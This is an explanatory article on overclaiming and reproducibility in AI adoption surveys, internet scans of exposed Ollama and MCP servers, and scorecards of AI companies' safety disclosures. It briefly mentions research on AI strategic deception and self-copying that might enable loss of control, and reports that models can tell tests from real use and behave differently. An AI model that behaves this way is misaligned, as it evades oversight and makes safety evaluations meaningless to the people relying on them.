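# Reproducibility and overclaiming in studies that measure AI deployment and AI companies' safety practices

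## What do AI governance measurement studies measure, and what is an overclaim?

AI governance measurement studies count or score how people and organisations deploy artificial intelligence (AI), or what AI developers do and disclose about safety. An overclaim is a statement that is stronger, broader or more certain than its evidence supports. Overclaims are easy to make in this field because the things people most want to know, such as how much AI is in use and how safe it is, are hard to observe from outside, so researchers usually have to count something related instead.

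### The kinds of study

Surveys collect reports from people or companies about what they do with AI. They produce adoption rates and occasionally claims about results, such as the often-repeated claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail.

Internet scans measure AI deployment without asking anyone about it. Researchers look for machines whose replies match a known AI program, and count them. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, accepts requests only from that computer unless someone changes a setting. For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS (a security firm's research group) and the scanning company Censys spent 293 days looking for copies that anyone on the internet could reach, and found 175,108 distinct hosts in 130 countries.

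A scorecard rates companies against a list of indicators. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is similar but scores what developers disclose.

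Some researchers audit other researchers' published evaluations. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits that might let an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three co-authors independently rated how well each study measured what it was meant to measure, and settled differences by majority vote. None of the 19 received a high rating for external validity, the degree to which findings carry over to real deployment.

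Finally, developers run safety tests before a release and report them in a system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk report and evaluations by outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) call this the most cooperative disclosure currently available, but object that Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk report.

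### Who uses the numbers

Legislators and regulators rely on these measurements, sometimes directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, and according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the EU's AI Office treats peer-reviewed research as an input to those standards. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while its capabilities were assessed. OpenAI released the model publicly in July 2026.

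Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which launched a "Safety Index" of models on 1 December, is intended for buyers. Investors look to surveys of AI use for signs that spending on AI will pay off. Journalists report all of these results to the public, with varying care. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which covered the Future of Life Institute's grades, explained that the reviewers relied largely on public documents and that four of the nine companies had not answered the institute's survey.

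In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a country's growth drops sharply once its debt passes a certain level, and governments used the finding to defend spending cuts. Peng (2015) describes a reanalysis by Herndon and colleagues, which found that a spreadsheet mistake had left out a few countries and, more seriously, that an unusual way of weighting the data had produced the threshold. With ordinary weights, the relationship between debt and growth was smoother. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, present the case as a warning to AI policymakers and link the paper to austerity, and austerity to hundreds of thousands of excess deaths in the United Kingdom. That causal chain is long, and governments may have wanted the cuts anyway. The case does show that governments can use a faulty number to defend a policy for years before anyone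 checks it.

### Five forms of overclaim

The denominator of a percentage is the full set of cases it is a share of, and a common overclaim replaces that set with a larger or more interesting one. In an invented example, 60% of the companies on an AI vendor's mailing list use AI, and the press release reads "60% of companies use AI". *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Of the servers it audited by live testing, 91.8% had no OAuth layer, a standard way of granting access. This does not mean that 91.8% of MCP servers are open to anyone, because the figure covers only servers that face the internet, and a server without OAuth may still require some other key. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), which reports a separate scan, acknowledges that it may have missed servers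 behind firewalls or on private networks, which are plausibly better protected.

The set a percentage describes can also change unintentionally. SentinelLABS writes that the "persistent backbone" of Ollama hosts is configured for action, and supports this with the finding that over 48% of hosts can call outside tools. But that is a share of all 175,108 hosts observed, of which only about 23,000 belong to the persistent core and 36% appeared exactly once. Measurement specialists make this mistake too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 78.2% defined what they measured. It first gives 47.8% as the share *of those definitions* that are contested, and later as the share of all benchmarks. If the first version is right, the share of all benchmarks is about 37%.

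A second way to overclaim is to present a proxy as the thing it stands for. In an invented example, an analyst counts downloads of a chatbot app and reports them as the number of people who rely on AI at work. The Artificial Analysis "Safety Index" is a real case of a broad name for a narrow measure. It combines five evaluations of how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis states that it left out bias, manipulation and data privacy for now, and that it chose harms almost everyone condemns. It tests open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, without the safety filters a provider might add, and tests proprietary models through their makers' own services. That makes sense for simulating a determined attacker, who would remove the filters, but the ranking is less useful to a buyer who plans to run an open model behind them.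 The index's name doesn't reflect any of these limits.

Another overclaim is to write "AI" when the evidence concerns one model or one firm. In an invented example, a single chatbot gets three in ten dosage questions wrong, and the headline is "AI gives wrong medical advice 30% of the time". A milder version generalizes from a group of firms to the whole industry. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, is based on grades for nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, which graded them, makes the same generalization when it calls existential safety the weakest domain "industry-wide". Nine leading developers are a fair sample of the companies that build the strongest models, but a poor one of the many thousands that build products on top of them.

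Researchers can also mistake a change in how something is measured for a change in the thing itself. In September 2025 the security group Cisco Talos used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that the same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026. It acknowledges that Shodan had become better at recognising such servers, but argues that this cannot account for a 22-fold rise. The improvement may account for most of the rise, since *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) had already counted 155,423 Ollama servers through FOFA, a rival search engine, in April 2025, five months before Cisco Talos's count.

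Scorecards run the same risk between editions. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Four companies' overall grades fell, and the institute describes one of them, xAI, as deteriorating. xAI may have deteriorated, but reviewers weight the indicators at their own discretion and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much of any fall comes from the new indicators.

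The last form of overclaim is treating a test result as proof of safety. In an invented example, a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in a test, and its maker announces that criminals cannot use it. A test covers only the requests its designers thought of, under conditions they chose. Vishwarupe and colleagues, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, write that models can now tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned business readers that the index's grades do not certify how safely any model performs in production.

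An overclaim can also understate risk. Uuk and colleagues judge the evidence for loss of control to be "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. They stress that the phrase is not a probability, so citing it as "experts find loss of control unlikely" is an overclaim. The evidence comes from models from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Reproducibility, replicability and construct validity

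Reproducibility and replicability have standard definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies that address the same question, each using its own data.

Computer scientists long used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) puts badges on papers whose artifacts (the code, data and other materials behind the results) have passed an independent check. Until May 2020, its "Results Replicated" badge meant that another team had obtained the result with the original artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that another team had done so with artifacts it built itself. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM swapped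 the two after a standards body recommended matching the usage of other sciences. ACM left existing badges unchanged, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means the same as a "Results Reproduced" badge from 2021.

The old sense is still in use. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, writing for a 2025 workshop on AI governance, call the same-setup check "replicability" and the different-setup check "reproducibility", because they think AI researchers are used to the word "reproducibility". D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, who ran such checks for a large systems conference, say in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (2025) that the field has no consensus on the term. When a paper calls its findings reproducible, a reader has to find out which check the word refers to.

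Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is named for. Bean and colleagues apply the idea to benchmarks, arguing that if a test of "intelligence" has low construct validity, a high score on it may be irrelevant or misleading. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, even though an author's argument that the design better reflected what users want could count as evidence.

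A study can be reproducible and still support an overclaim. Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 "LLM services" (LLM stands for large language model) open to the public internet by searching FOFA for the signatures of 15 programs. The published counts add up to exactly that total. But 29,057 of the entries, about 9%, come from two general tools, Jupyter Notebook, which people use for all sorts of data analysis, and FastAPI, a kit for building web services of any kind. The researchers checked a sample of hits by hand, but only to confirm which program was running, so a notebook server with no language model would pass.

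New data would not help either, because a second team that ran the same searches a month later would include the notebooks again and report a successful replication. The National Academies note more generally that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. *Reproducible research can still be wrong* (Leek and Peng, 2015) makes the same point about reproducibility.

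Reproducibility is useful in a more limited way, because it lets other people find mistakes. In Peng's account of the debt paper, critics could find the problems in the analysis because they could reproduce it. Similarly, anyone can subtract the notebooks from Hou and colleagues' total because the paper lists the count for each program.

### Descriptive and normative claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim that often appear together. A descriptive claim reports a measurement, such as the model's score on a test. A normative claim makes a judgement, such as that the model is safe enough to release or that its safeguards are adequate. They classify a paper's claim as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a deployment decision, or argues that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate.

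In their example, a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a public test set. To check that number, an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules, the method of judging answers and the exact version of the model. Calling the model "safe enough" also requires a reason for setting the bar at 94% rather than 99%, and evidence that the prompts resemble what real users with bad intentions would try. If they do, the model would answer about 600 of every 10,000 such requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers enable people to do, which the refusal rate does not measure, and on how much harm a society is willing to accept.

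Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that reproducibility is highest for low-stakes benchmark scores and close to zero for the conclusions about systemic risk that governance depends on most. They are advocating a reform, and their ranking is a judgement rather than a count, but the redactions in the Mythos Preview risk report are consistent with it.

The rule considers only what authors argue, so it misses what a name can imply. Artificial Analysis publishes scores and never states that any model is safe enough for any use, so on a strict reading its claims are descriptive. But it offers the index to people choosing models, and a purchasing manager who sees one model above another on a list headed "Safety" is likely to take the ranking as advice.

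## Why do estimates of AI deployment disagree?

Good surveys put AI use in the United States at the end of 2025 at 18%, 32%, 41% and 78%. The figures differ because the researchers counted different things, weighted them differently, and asked different people different questions. The US Census Bureau's business survey shows how much a few words affect the results, because the Bureau reworded its question partway through.

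### The Census Bureau changes its question

Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses from a sample of 1.2 million, so each business gets it every twelve weeks. Answering is voluntary (U.S. Census Bureau, *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Board, reports that about 20,000 businesses answered each round in late 2025, or one in ten of those sent the survey.

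From September 2023 the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) contrasts this with simple tasks like drafting emails, which the question did not ask about. The phrase also left out many other uses of AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) cites a European survey in which only 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

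In November 2025 the Bureau changed its question to ask about AI use "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. Few firms can have started using AI in those few weeks, so nearly all of the increase came from the change in wording.

The Bureau therefore started a new time series, since a single line would have shown a sudden near-doubling of adoption. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would not have worked, because the effect varied too much between industries. Allen's numbers imply that measured adoption rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services, but from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing, where much AI use presumably happens in the office and not on the production line.

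The Census Bureau's rewording of its question about AI use made new estimates hard to compare with earlier ones. Ramp (2026), a company that sells corporate cards and publishes its own estimate of AI adoption, reports that a Census economist opposed the change because the Bureau could no longer track growth since 2023. The old series is still useful for measuring growth before the change. It shows that AI use in production grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, from a little under 6% of firms to a little under 10%. Ramp, which supported the change, is therefore wrong to write that rewording a question makes the earlier data essentially worthless.

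In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart that appeared to show AI use at the largest companies slipping from about 14% to 12%. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later and put the figure at 40.7%, but that came from the Census Bureau's new question. The old question had ended within weeks of Apollo's chart, so the Census data can't show whether the dip was a real slowdown or noise.

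The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", reminds respondents that the old name was AI, and gives different examples from the November 2025 version. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now answer "do not know", compared with the 10% to 11% that Allen found at the end of 2025. The article acknowledges that nobody has established a link between the increase and the new name.

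The share answering yes shows no obvious break after the name change. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that reproduces the Census data, lists 24.6% for the last two weeks under the old name, then 24.2%, then 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, its latest figure. The rate can move by more than that between rounds without any change of wording (it fell by 1.4 points in early February 2026), so two readings can't rule out a small effect.

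### Four figures for late 2025

Allen compares the Census survey with two others. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals about their own use of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asks senior executives about their firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) provides the fourth figure by weighting the Census answers by employment.

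| Figure | Share of what | Who answered | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Businesses with employees, each counted once | Whoever filled in the Census form | AI in any business function in the last two weeks |
| 32% | The same businesses, each weighted by its number of employees | The same | The same |
| 41% | Workers | Individuals, from a survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people | Using generative AI for their job |
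| 78% | The labor force, classified by employer | 1,032 executives | Use by the firm of any of seven kinds of technology |

Whether a study counts firms or workers matters because firms vary so much in size. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but about 27% of employment. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and 56% of employment.

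Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 910 employees and does use AI, and 200 of those employees use it themselves. Then it is correct that 10% of firms use AI, that 91% of workers are at a firm that uses it, and that 20% of workers use it themselves.

Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, because large American firms use AI more than small ones, but that is still far below the 78% from the survey of executives. Allen thinks differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis are probably the biggest reason the surveys disagree. I'd put less weight on that explanation than Allen does for the gap between these two surveys, since employment weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points.

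Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how the surveys word their questions. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing and "other", and counted a firm as an adopter if it used any of them. When Allen counts only large language models, the adoption rate from the same executives' answers is 54%, so the definition of AI alone accounts for 24 percentage points.

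Firms may report more AI use when a survey lists specific technologies. The main European survey asks firms about eight, and the St. Louis Fed used its results to predict what American firms would report if asked about AI use for any purpose. The prediction was 34%, twice what the Census Bureau then measured. The St. Louis Fed suspects that a single general question misses uses that a list would bring to mind, and two Census supplements that asked in more detail did find higher rates. Still, it concludes that the gap between worker surveys and firm surveys was "mostly illusory", which is a strong conclusion given how far its prediction was from the measured rate.

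Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. Executives have a better overview of their firms, but Allen notes that they may feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency initiative. The person filling in the Census form may not know whether the firm uses AI. The Bureau keeps "do not know" answers in the denominator. In Kent Applied's figures for healthcare businesses, 27.6% said yes and 63.0% said no, which leaves 9.4% unaccounted for. Dropping those who didn't know would have raised the 18% estimate for late 2025 to about 20%.

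Even the same respondents can give different answers about the same firm. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some respondents evidently don't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business.

The Census survey's 23% of firms becomes 41% when firms are weighted by employment, the same figure as in the worker survey. These matching figures conflict, because if 41% of workers use AI themselves, the share of workers at firms where anybody uses it should be well above 41%, unless nearly everyone at those firms does. Either Census respondents are missing much of their colleagues' AI use or the worker survey includes people the Census survey leaves out, such as government employees and the self-employed, and both could be true.

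All of these figures count light and heavy use alike. In the worker survey, 41% of workers use generative AI at work, but only 12% used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI, while the executives themselves use it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Adoption rates don't measure whether AI benefits the firms that use it, which is what people want to know when they repeat the claim that 95% of pilots fail.

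### Counting servers instead of asking people

Results from internet scans differ even more than survey results, although scans don't depend on respondents' memories or how they read a question. Published counts of exposed Ollama servers in 2025 range from about 1,100 to about 175,000.

Estimates disagree partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a server. A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections, and Ollama normally uses port 11434. If a scanner finds that port open, some program is listening there, but it could be something other than Ollama. A reply in Ollama's format is better evidence, a list of installed models is better still, and an answer from one of those models is the best of the four. None of this shows that anyone relies on the machine, which is what "deployed" suggests to most readers.

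Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) shows how much a count shrinks as the criteria for counting a host get stricter. On one day in September 2025, the company saw Ollama on 21,100 hosts. Removing those that looked like decoys left 10,600. The company then sent two harmless questions to each remaining host, and about 1,500 answered at least one.

| Study | Count | Window | Rule | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
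| Hou and colleagues | 155,423 | One search-engine query, April 2025 | Matches Ollama's signature on its usual port | No removal described |
| SentinelLABS | 175,108 | Cumulative over 293 days | Seen running Ollama at least once | No removal described |
| Censys | 21,100 | One day, September 2025 | Seen running Ollama on any port | Included |
| Censys | 10,600 | Same day | Same | Hosts with more than 45 services removed |
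| Censys | 1,500 | Follow-up of the 10,600 | Answered at least one question | Same |

SentinelLABS counted hosts over 293 days and Censys counted them in one day, which explains most of the difference between their estimates. A cumulative count grows with each day of scanning because it adds new hosts and keeps those that have gone offline. SentinelLABS recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, so it can't have seen more hosts than that on an average day. That is close to the 21,100 Censys saw. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a similar difference between the nearly 20,000 servers on Shodan and the 152,137 that another team accumulated over 362 days.

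The count by Hou and colleagues comes from a query on a single date but is as large as the cumulative counts. A plausible explanation is that FOFA, the search engine they used, keeps machines in its index for some time after they go offline.

A long window also inflates the count by including some computers more than once. SentinelLABS found 56% of its hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. Such providers often give customers a new address from time to time, so one computer can be counted as several hosts. Some of the hosts that SentinelLABS describes as transient may therefore be machines that stayed online but changed address. Hou and colleagues' overall total can also count a machine twice, because it counts Open WebUI, a dashboard that people often install on top of Ollama, separately from Ollama.

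Decoys are harder to deal with. Security researchers run honeypots, machines that imitate vulnerable systems, to attract and study attackers. Censys became suspicious because more than half of the hosts it found were in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the hosts there offered 49 or more services each, while no host at Hetzner, the next largest provider, offered more than 26. Few real machines run that many public services at once. Hou and colleagues found 88,257 services at Amazon and attributed the concentration to how easy and cheap cloud hosting is, but some of those services may also be decoys.

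The cutoff of 45 services was a judgement call, and Censys doesn't report how often it is wrong, so readers can't correct the count. The cutoff also can't catch a decoy that imitates only Ollama. Elzer and colleagues built one, with realistic delays and no language model behind it, and ran four copies for 84 days in 2026. The simpler version gives a fixed reply to any question, so it would have passed Censys' strictest test. But some of the 9,100 hosts that didn't answer Censys were probably real servers that were busy or slow, so the true number could be higher or lower than 1,500.

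Decoys can also distort counts of other kinds of equipment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), a study of industrial control systems, warns that scanners' automatic filters probably mistake some decoys for real devices and vice versa. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) reviewed earlier counts of medical imaging servers exposed to the internet and found that most ignored decoys. One study that identified 3,806 servers filtered decoys out but didn't explain how, so nobody can check the result.

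A stricter detection rule solves at least part of the problem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* used search engines to find candidate servers, then contacted each one and kept only those that correctly completed the opening exchange of the MCP protocol. This check excludes machines that have gone offline and programs that only resemble MCP servers, but it would not exclude a well-built decoy.

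Scans also miss many installations, including any copy of Ollama left on its default settings. Censys found that over a quarter of the Ollama instances it could see were not on the usual port, and the query that Hou and colleagues describe would have missed those. Since nobody knows the total number of installations, a count of exposed servers can't be used to calculate an adoption rate or the share of users who left their server open.

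### What a deployment figure has to state

To interpret a figure for AI deployment, a reader needs to know its unit, denominator, question wording or detection rule, date, and weighting. Scans usually have no denominator or weights, but the reader needs to know how long the scan window was and how duplicates and decoys were handled.

All of this fits into a sentence or two. The latest Census figure could be reported as "In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of US businesses with employees, each counted once, said they had used 'Super Intelligence', formerly called AI, in any business function." The scan could be reported as "On one day in September 2025, Censys found Ollama on about 10,600 internet hosts, after removing those with more than 45 services as likely decoys."

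The summary of FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that "more than half of all businesses" paid for an AI product or service as of September 2026. The Census figure for that month was about 24%. The FRED figure appears to come from Ramp, whose estimate for December 2025 was 46.6%. Ramp has data only on payments by companies that use its cards and software, and those companies are probably more inclined than most to buy new software. Counting payments also includes subscriptions that nobody uses and leaves out free tools. If the data are Ramp's, an accurate summary would say that more than half of the businesses that use Ramp paid for an AI product or service in September 2026.

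## Do scorecards of AI companies measure safety practice or disclosure?

Scorecards of AI companies mostly measure disclosure. Outsiders can't watch a company test its models or secure its computers, so they score what it publishes about this work and what it tells them when they ask. A low score can mean that the company does little, or that it does a lot but discloses little of it. People who see only a headline about failing grades will tend to assume that the company does little.

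### How to build a scorecard

The scorers first choose indicators, which work best as questions with a definite answer, such as whether a company discloses who provided its computing power. Then they gather evidence on each company from its documents, a questionnaire, or both. They score every company on every indicator, ideally with two people scoring separately and then settling their differences. Some teams send each company its draft scores and let it dispute them. Finally, they combine the scores into a total.

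A combined score always involves weights, even when it is a simple sum of points. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives one point for each of its 100 indicators, but 12 concern how companies acquire training data and three concern accountability, such as whistleblower protection. Data acquisition therefore counts four times as much as accountability.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

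*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, that companies adapt for many products. Of its 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 cover what went into a model (data, labor, computing power), 30 cover the model itself, including tests for risks, and 36 cover what happens after release. A company earns a point for publishing the information, whatever the information is. For example, a company that discloses its whistleblower protection policy would earn a point whether the policy is weak or strong.

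The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer), half as many as in 2024. The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six companies they considered too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI). Others that declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score.

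For the six companies that didn't report, the researchers also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, that independently searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found more than the human team on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and the humans found more on eight. The agent was good at collecting facts scattered over many web pages but worse at reading long technical documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked everything it found. Without the agent, some of the information the humans missed would presumably have counted as undisclosed, so scorecards compiled by hand may understate what companies disclose.

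Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and discussed the rest. Each company then had a week to first respond to its draft scores. This stage raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Seven companies scored between 26 and 46. Mistral got 18, and Midjourney and xAI got 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat them. Only IBM released what an outsider would need to repeat its tests of risks.

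### Did transparency fall from 58 to 40?

Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that progress on transparency "has deteriorated", citing a fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. (The 2025 average is 40.69, which rounds to 41.) But the two averages cover different sets of companies, 14 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, with only nine in both. The table shows eight of those nine.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
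|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | The researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | The researchers |

AI21 Labs, the ninth company, fell slightly, to 66. If "slightly" means by less than OpenAI's 14 points, the nine companies fell by five to seven points on average, while the headline average fell by 17. Roughly two-thirds of the headline drop therefore comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the five companies that left averaged, by subtraction, a little over 60 in 2024.

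Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers also rewrote the test. Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were revised. Many became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that now give a company a point for information it doesn't have if it names the supplier that does. The Census Bureau started a new series after rewording a single question about AI use, but the index's averages continue as one series despite a much larger change.

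The way the researchers collected evidence changed too. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without those two, the average fall among the remaining seven companies is only about one or two points, with IBM's gain offsetting Meta's loss. Excluding Mistral slightly understates the fall, because its decline was partly real: anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

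The rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 has a similar explanation. In 2023 the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024 the companies wrote reports and published new information in them on 16.6 indicators on average, and Wan and colleagues credit this change with much of the improvement. Publishing the information did increase transparency, but the increase depended on companies taking part, and half as many did in 2025.

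The best evidence for a real decline in transparency is in individual disclosures. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. Seven of the nine companies in both editions got lower scores on a mostly new and often stricter set of questions, and several stopped publishing information they had published before. These results don't support the claim that the industry became a third less transparent in a year.

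### Scoring promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that keep the original wording. They scored the 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

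Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to how much companies' documents vary in detail. Companies had promised, for example, to empower trust and safety teams and to protect children, without saying what either would involve.

All the researchers discussed each disagreement until they settled on a score, and they wrote more specific criteria as they went. To get the point for trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers were more lenient on child protection and credited any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection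 organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Both readings are defensible, but another group of researchers could easily have been stricter on child protection and more lenient on trust and safety teams, which would have produced different scores.

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The study's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores of the individual companies work out to 17%.)

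The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%. But eight of them make no models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave all eight full marks. Each received four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points, without having to do anything. The researchers made no such allowance on protecting model weights for companies that develop few or no models of their own. They acknowledge that this commitment doesn't suit those companies and recommend that governments tailor future commitments to each company's role.

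### Rating safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 of them for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on it.

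One criterion is whether the company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic got 75%, because its framework describes a similar position in detail. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the other eight companies got 0%.

The researchers also weight each criterion by how important they think it is. If this one made up a tenth of the risk governance section, it would contribute 7.5 points to Anthropic's governance score of 49%. The four sections count equally, so it would add just under two points to Anthropic's overall score of 34%.

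Small changes to the section weights can change the ranking. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but Google DeepMind would be ahead if the section on reducing risks counted double. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if governance didn't count.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard was deliberately aspirational. A company that copied the best practice from every framework would still get only 54%. The ratings cover only what the frameworks say, so reporting that AI companies are "18% safe", or that they do 18% of what they should, would be an overclaim.

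The scores are also hard to compare over time. SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, used all public documents, including system cards and research papers, while this one uses only the frameworks. The researchers rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### Grades from a panel of experts

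The Future of Life Institute uses expert judgment, while the other scorers use checklists. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, its staff collected evidence until 3 June and organized it by indicator. Reviewers then gave each company a letter grade for a whole domain, such as risk assessment, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Not every reviewer graded every domain. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers and then across the six domains. Anthropic's C+ corresponds to 2.66. Since the domains count equally, the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

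Experts can consider things that a checklist of disclosures misses. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development, whereas on a checklist a company that publishes a weaker policy can keep its point for disclosure. The index also covers some conduct directly, through safety benchmarks, reported incidents and military contracts.

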